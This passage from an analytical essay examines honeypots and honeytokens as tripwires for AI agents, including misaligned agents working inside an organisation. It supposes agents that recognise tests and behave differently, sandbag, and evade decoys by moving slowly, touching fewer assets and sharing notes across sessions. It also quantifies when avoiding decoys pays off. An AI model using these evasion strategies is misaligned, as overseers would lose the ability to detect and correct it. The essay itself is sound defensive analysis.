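Mistakes are more serious when a decoy does more than raise an alarm or block access. Vero and colleagues set up some of their honeypots to carefully plant misleading instructions when a visitor seemed to be an AI agent. The honeypots also planted them in replies to harmless test requests, and the share of ordinary functional tests they passed fell from 84% to 62%. A legitimate agent that reached such a honeypot by accident might receive instructions that disrupt its work.

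### Does the added complexity weaken security?

Decoys, like anything added to a network, can have faults. The NCSC warns that badly configured tools may miss threats, create a false sense of security and even let intruders in. Ghifiardi found two faults in the monitoring software for his own experiment. Neither affected the part of the system that blocked attackers, but one could have let requests through to other internal machines. He was working on a small laboratory system and thinking about security throughout, so a busy company could easily make similar mistakes.

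High-interaction honeypots carry the greatest risk. The American catalogue of security controls calls for isolating decoys to keep malicious code from spreading to working systems. Open Security Architecture's copy adds that some uses may need legal advice first.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* analyses attackers who set off a breach alarm at a site they haven't breached. Such an alarm can create a great deal of unnecessary work. If alarms shut down agents automatically, attackers can also use them to stop legitimate work, which is another reason to prefer short pauses.

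Deception could plausibly confuse an organisation's own staff too, though there is less evidence about this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 90% of organisations in the NCSC trials preferred not to advertise that they used deception. If they also keep it from their staff, someone may waste hours repairing a fake server. Misleading documents could do more damage, because an employee or security agent who believed Tracebit's fake report about decoys might leave a real weakness unrepaired.

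The usual reply is that these problems come mostly from complex decoys, while a honeytoken is just a piece of text. A fake password that opens nothing runs no software and gives an intruder no machine to take over. CISA therefore advises starting with simple decoys and says no decoy should offer a route to real systems or privileges. In SC Media UK's *CISA Wants CNI Firms To Use Cyber Decoys*, Daniel dos Santos of the security company Forescout similarly says that decoys can add monitoring to industrial networks, where some other controls are hard to apply, without disrupting operations.

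Honeytokens have also worked in practice. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on Grafana Labs, a software company, in which an intruder stole credentials and checked whether they worked. One was a honeytoken, which immediately raised an alarm.

The reply is convincing for the token itself, but a token still needs a system to send the alarm and someone to answer it. A token can also fail unnoticed. According to *WiP*, some fake documents alert their owner only when opened, and may not do so if the intruder reads them offline. An organisation can reduce this risk by setting off its own tokens from time to time, though this adds a little upkeep.

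Nobody appears to have published a count of break-ins that decoys caused, so that risk can't be compared directly with the number of intrusions decoys reveal. The objection rests mainly on warnings and individual faults, and the reply rests mostly on reasoning about how simple tokens are. Evidence from both sides suggests that the risk depends on what a decoy can do. A password that opens nothing adds very little risk, while a real server or an automatic shutdown adds a good deal. Moving-target defense is harder to justify on these grounds, because it changes systems that people are using and adds load and delay even when nobody is attacking.

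## What would an adversary that expects decoys do?

Fake passwords are cheap and carry little risk, but they work as tripwires only while intruders keep touching them. Most of the AI agents in the experiments so far had little reason to plan for decoys, but that will probably change. Tracebit expects its findings to end up in the training data for new models, and a model trained on text about honeytokens can treat any network as possibly containing them, even without a warning.

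### Ignore, avoid, slow down or give up

An agent that expects decoys but can't tell which assets are fake has four broad options.

| Response | Alarms | What the defender gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the possibility | As many as before | An early warning | The agent finishes before anyone responds |
| Avoid whatever looks too easy | Fewer | The agent passes up some real weaknesses too | It finds a route that looks ordinary |
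| Touch less, and more slowly | Few | Time, and a smaller area at risk | It does harm with access it already has |
| Give up | None after that point | No harm for now | Nobody learns that the agent was there |

The defender benefits most when an agent disregards the possibility of decoys, provided someone responds to the alarm. Many models behaved this way in the Honeyquest questionnaire, where they identified a trap and attacked it anyway.

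An agent that avoids anything resembling bait gives the defender a partial win, because it also passes up real weaknesses. A password in a shared file may be bait or an employee's mistake, and an agent that leaves all such files alone passes up the mistakes too. But if the bait is conspicuous and the real weaknesses are not, the agent can avoid the bait without passing up the weaknesses. The advice in *Hacking the Hackers* to make bait obvious therefore works only against agents that take the bait. Cox (2025), in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, recommends a variety of decoys because variety creates doubt, and mentions planting some that look like honeypots. An agent that avoids those may overestimate its safety among the ordinary-looking decoys.

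If an outside attacker gives up, the defender has clearly won, even without knowing it. The benefit is less certain when the agent belongs to the organisation, because a misaligned agent that decides against stealing data today stays in service with the same goal and may get a better chance later.

### When touching an asset stops paying

Whether an agent should give up depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The rule for attacking a suspected trap applies to any asset. If *p* is the chance that the asset is a decoy, *G* the gain from a real one and *L* the loss from getting caught, touching it pays on average only if

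*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose an agent loses nine times as much by touching a decoy as it gains by touching a real asset. If one of ten assets that look alike is a decoy, the agent gains *G* nine times out of ten and loses 9*G* once, so it breaks even on average. With one more decoy, it would lose on average by touching any of them.

At the limit, the number of decoys for each real asset is *G*/*L*. The table applies this to a network with 900 real assets.

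| Loss from getting caught | Decoys needed | Share of all assets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 9 | 1% |
| 9 times the gain | 100 | 10% |
| Equal to the gain | 900 | 50% |
| A tenth of the gain | 9,000 | 91% |
| Nothing | No number is enough | – |

Fewer decoys are needed if the agent has to pass through several unfamiliar assets to reach a single goal. If 2% of the assets are decoys and the agent needs six assets, its chance of touching at least one decoy is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. That is over the limit for an agent that would lose nine times what it could gain.

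In this calculation, *p* is the agent's estimate of the share of decoys, which may differ from the true share. A defender could in principle deter an agent without having any decoys, by persuading it that there are many. Decoys that nobody suspects deter no one, but they catch more intruders. Deterrence and detection therefore conflict to some extent, because an agent that stays away for fear of decoys never sets one off.

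### Agents that can tell, or don't care

The calculation assumes that the agent can't distinguish decoys from real assets. Suppose it can spot a share *s* of the decoys and never mistakes a real asset for one. Among the assets it is still willing to touch, the chance of meeting a decoy falls to

*p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*).

If a network has 900 real assets and 100 decoys, and the agent spots 97% of the decoys, each remaining asset has only about a 1 in 300 chance of being a decoy. Touching one is then well worth the risk for the agent again. The defender would need about 3,300 decoys to restore the deterrent.

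*Say Shibboleth* reports that a penetration-testing agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt told it what to look for, and in 19% without that prompt. At the 19% identification rate, the defender would need only about 123 decoys, so what the prompt tells the agent matters far more than most things the defender could change.

Ready-made honeypots are probably the easiest kind to recognise because anyone can study their code. A decoy that a defender builds to match its own network should be harder. How often an agent mistakes real machines for honeypots also matters. If it wrongly rejected half of them, it could attack the other half fairly safely, but its mistakes would protect the machines it avoided.

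An agent can also recognize a decoy too late to avoid detection. On the public internet, it can inspect a suspicious machine and leave, and the operator learns little because strangers connect all the time. Inside a private network, where nobody has a reason to contact a decoy, connecting to inspect it can raise an alarm. Honeytokens are even harder to check without raising one. Rouxii's skill would save an agent from wasting an hour in a honeypot, but it might not keep the agent from being noticed.

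The deterrent also fails if the agent doesn't mind getting caught. For a criminal with replacement agents ready, the loss from getting caught, *L*, is close to zero, so almost any share of decoys is worth risking. A misaligned agent inside an organisation may also have little to lose if it expects its operators to replace it with a newer model next week.

An agent's expected loss also depends on how often staff respond to alarms, so unanswered alarms weaken deterrence as well as detection, at least against an agent that has learned how its operators behave. If an agent would lose nine times its gain when staff respond, but they respond to only one alarm in ten, its expected loss from each decoy it touches is 0.9 times the gain. The defender would then need 1,000 decoys to deter it instead of 100.

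It is unclear whether current models weigh risks in this way, because the Honeyquest questionnaire had no penalty for touching a trap. A test that varied the penalty would show whether it changes how often models touch traps.

### Does a warning stop AI agents?

If the agent's belief about decoys matters so much, telling it about them should change its behavior. In the Tularosa study, telling human testers about decoys had mixed effects. For AI agents, the evidence comes mainly from two studies that seem to disagree.

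Tracebit repeated the Tularosa design with ten models in June 2026. Telling an agent that deception might be present cut full break-ins from 20% of runs to 3%. That gap is much too large to be chance. Even if only a quarter of the 951 runs had the warning and another quarter did not, there would have been about 7 full break-ins with it and 48 without it. hrbrmstr singles out a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7.

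In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, by contrast, models that named traps more often were no better at avoiding them. It is odd that awareness of decoys made so little difference there when a vague warning made so much in Tracebit's cloud account. *Honeyquest for LLMs* says the cause could be the test environment, the prompts, the kinds of deception or something else, and calls for experiments to separate these.

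Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included Opus 4.7, and it fell for most of the bait in the questionnaire.

The studies may not contradict each other. The questionnaire compared models that mentioned traps often with models that mentioned them rarely. It had no unwarned group, so it could not measure the effect of a warning. An instruction to look for traps might have lowered every model's rate without the study detecting it.

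The length of the task probably matters too. A full break-in takes many decisions, so a small change in each can greatly change the chance of completing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has to take ten risky steps. If it takes each one with a probability of 85%, it completes all ten about 20% of the time. If a warning lowers that probability to 70%, the agent completes all ten only about 3% of the time. A fall from 85% to 70% would look modest in a questionnaire, but over ten steps it would reproduce Tracebit's result.

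Tracebit's scoring may exaggerate the effect. In its July study, Tracebit counted a complete compromise only if the agent gained administrator rights and left itself a lasting way back in. Agents gained administrator rights in 57% of the control runs and did both in 36%. If the June figures use the same definition, a warned agent that decided a back door was too risky would count as a failed attack even if it had taken over the account.

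The agents' instructions differed as well. In the July study, Tracebit told its agents to act stealthily where possible. If it did the same in June, an agent that heard about decoys had a reason to hold back that a model in the questionnaire did not have.

Models may also be suggestible. *AI Agents vs. Canaries* says that models tend to agree with whatever people put in front of them. The comment is about using AI to help with research, but the same tendency could make an agent that is told about deception treat everything it finds as fake. Cox gives an example from 2025, in which a reminder that honeypots might be present completely reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice about which cloud resources to attack. That was a single conversation with a model that is now old. An attacker that overreacts to a hint is easier to stop than one that adjusts its estimate of *p* sensibly, but this weakness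 may disappear as models improve.

These results measure break-ins, but a tripwire depends on whether the agent touches a decoy. A warned agent might fail to break in because it avoided the decoys, which would deprive the defender of alarms. Or it might keep touching them and then doubt everything else, which would give the defender both the alarm and the delay. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ARTEX still fell for some fake secrets despite instructions to distrust convenient shortcuts. This is a little evidence for the second possibility, but the study had no comparison without those instructions.

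### Who would give the warning?

Tracebit doubts that defenders can use its result, because "we don't write the prompts an attacker gives their agent". But attackers might add a warning themselves, hoping to make their agents more careful, as Cox expected in 2025. If the June result holds, a general warning does the attacker more harm than good, while Rouxii's more specific instructions help. An attacker who knows both results would choose the specific instructions.

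Defenders control what an agent reads once it is inside. In Tracebit's October test, a fake security report described real targets as decoys, which was in effect a false disclosure. It stopped nearly all the attacks by four models but seemed to speed up GPT-6 Astra. Such a warning reveals where the defender has been looking, which may help a model that doubts the report.

An honest notice would avoid this problem because it names no assets. It could resemble the Tularosa notice and appear at every login. Agents might dismiss it, since newer models often distrust text that seems aimed at them. But in *Say Shibboleth*, more than half of the agents that spotted a planted instruction concluded that the machine was a trap, and that conclusion is nearly as good for deterrence as believing the notice.

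Organisations write the prompts for their own agents, so Tracebit's objection does not apply to them. They could tell every agent that some files and accounts outside its task are decoys. In theory, this would not hinder an agent that stays within its task, but the agent might become suspicious of files it needs, much as Tracebit's attackers seem to have become suspicious of real targets. An organisation could easily check this by comparing how much ordinary work its agents complete with and without the notice.

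Such a notice would also make an innocent explanation for an alarm less likely, because an agent that read it and still touched a decoy would have ignored a clear rule. But a misaligned agent that fears getting caught would be less likely to touch one. The organisation would get fewer and more informative alarms, and would know less about what its agents would do if they thought nobody was watching.

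### Agents that recognise a test

Much of what researchers know about agents going out of bounds comes from tests, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better during it. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked an agent to find out what it could about its surroundings, and the agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. The experiment shows that an agent can reach that conclusion when asked to investigate, but provides less evidence of how often agents do so unprompted.

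The same formula describes the agent's choice. If *p* is the chance that an opportunity to misbehave is part of a test, an agent with a lot to lose should behave well whenever *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). The agent has to behave well in real work only if it can't tell real work from tests. If it can, its test results will make it look safer than it is. AISI mentions a related worry, that an agent might deliberately perform badly to appear less capable.

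Decoys in live systems have an advantage over a separate test because the work around them is real. Nothing else about the situation suggests an evaluation, so the agent has to recognise the decoy itself. The decoy still has to fit in with the real files. Tracebit warns that AI can process enough data to pick out old decoys that no longer match their surroundings, and that a test passed three months ago therefore offers little reassurance.

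### Do tripwires catch only the careless?

A common and partly justified worry is that tripwires catch careless agents and miss careful ones, which are more dangerous. Rouxii shows that an agent with the right instructions can recognise many honeypots. Ghifiardi found that an agent that already has a working route to its goal may never go near a decoy.

Tracebit's July study provides some evidence on the other side. Its agents were told to act stealthily, though not warned about decoys, and no run completed an attack without setting off an alarm. But there were few successes to judge from. Only 15% of the runs with a decoy completed any attack, so if those runs made up about half of the 152, there were about 11 successes. Even though all 11 set off an alarm, the true share of successful attacks that don't could still be as high as 24%.

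Those agents also had orders to explore the whole account and achieve as much as possible, which made it hard to be stealthy. Tracebit notes that the most serious attacks nearly always involved enough exploration to reach the decoy. An agent that wanted one particular file could have been more careful.

Unless an agent can recognise decoys, it can avoid them only by touching less of the network, however careful it is. The worry is therefore strongest for an agent that has both motive and inside knowledge, such as one that helps to maintain the network and has seen the list of decoys.

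A defender can also accidentally teach a careless agent to avoid decoys. If an organisation retrains a model each time it touches a decoy, the model may learn to stay within its task, or it may learn to recognise decoys. Either would stop the alarms. Testing the model with a kind of decoy not used in the training would help show which it had learned.

### What silence shows

If careful agents avoid decoys, a month without an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. How much weaker depends on what share of the agents are careful.

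Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents are misaligned and looking for a chance to act. We chose a high share to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that harmless agents never touch a decoy, and that in a month decoys catch 96% of careless misaligned agents and 10% of careful ones.

| Who the 100 misaligned agents are | Caught | Still in service | Misaligned share of the silent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
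| All careless | 96 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Half careless, half careful | 53 | 47 | 5% |
| All careful | 10 | 90 | 9% |

If an agent doesn't trigger the tripwire, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 10% to 0.4% in the first case, but only to 9% in the last. In the mixed case the chance halves, which is useful, but 45 of the 47 misaligned agents that remain are careful ones. The tripwire has removed the agents that were easiest to catch and given the organisation a mistaken view of the rest.

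The 96% is close to the rate of early warnings that Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports for the successful attacks in Tracebit's June study. In about one in 25 of those attacks, the decoys gave no warning in time. The 10% for careful agents is a guess. To interpret a lack of alerts, an organisation would need to know how often decoys catch an agent that expects them, has a lot to lose and has no need to explore. No published measurement of this appears to exist.

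A longer run of sessions without an alarm isn't necessarily more reassuring. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of touching a decoy in each session, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 sessions without an alarm. But an agent that follows a rule, such as never using a password it wasn't given, makes the same choice every time, so 300 sessions without an alarm provide almost no more evidence than one.

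An organisation can better interpret a lack of alarms by running agents that try to reach a goal without touching a decoy, and counting how often they succeed. The instructions in these trials should give the agents a reason to be careful, for example by ending the run at the first alarm. A month without alarms is some evidence that no agent is misbehaving if decoys catch 80% of the test agents, but very little if they catch only 10%.

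### The price of caution

The usual reply to these objections is that a cautious agent has to check assets before touching them, work more slowly and leave some opportunities alone, so a decoy can protect a network without triggering an alert. Tracebit's June result is the best evidence for this, because agents warned about decoys completed far fewer attacks, even though the warning did not include the decoys' locations.

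Caution can slow an agent considerably. Suppose it has to look through 50 unfamiliar assets to find the one it wants. At one a minute, the search takes less than an hour. At one a day, to avoid attention, it takes about seven weeks, during which the defender may change the passwords, replace the decoys or retire the model. Cox describes decoys that change continuously along with the systems around them, so an agent's notes about what is safe also go out of date.

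Delay matters less to an agent with no deadline. An AI agent doesn't get bored, and an organisation may run the same model in thousands of sessions a day. If those sessions share notes, the model can spread a slow search across many of them. If they share no memory, a patient agent has to restart its search in each session, so restricting what agents can pass on to later sessions makes a cautious search harder.

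How much an agent loses by avoiding unfamiliar assets depends on how much access it already has. If it is confined to one code repository, it gives up nearly everything else in the network. An agent that administers the whole network gives up very little, because it can do most of the harm it might want to do with accounts and machines it uses every day.
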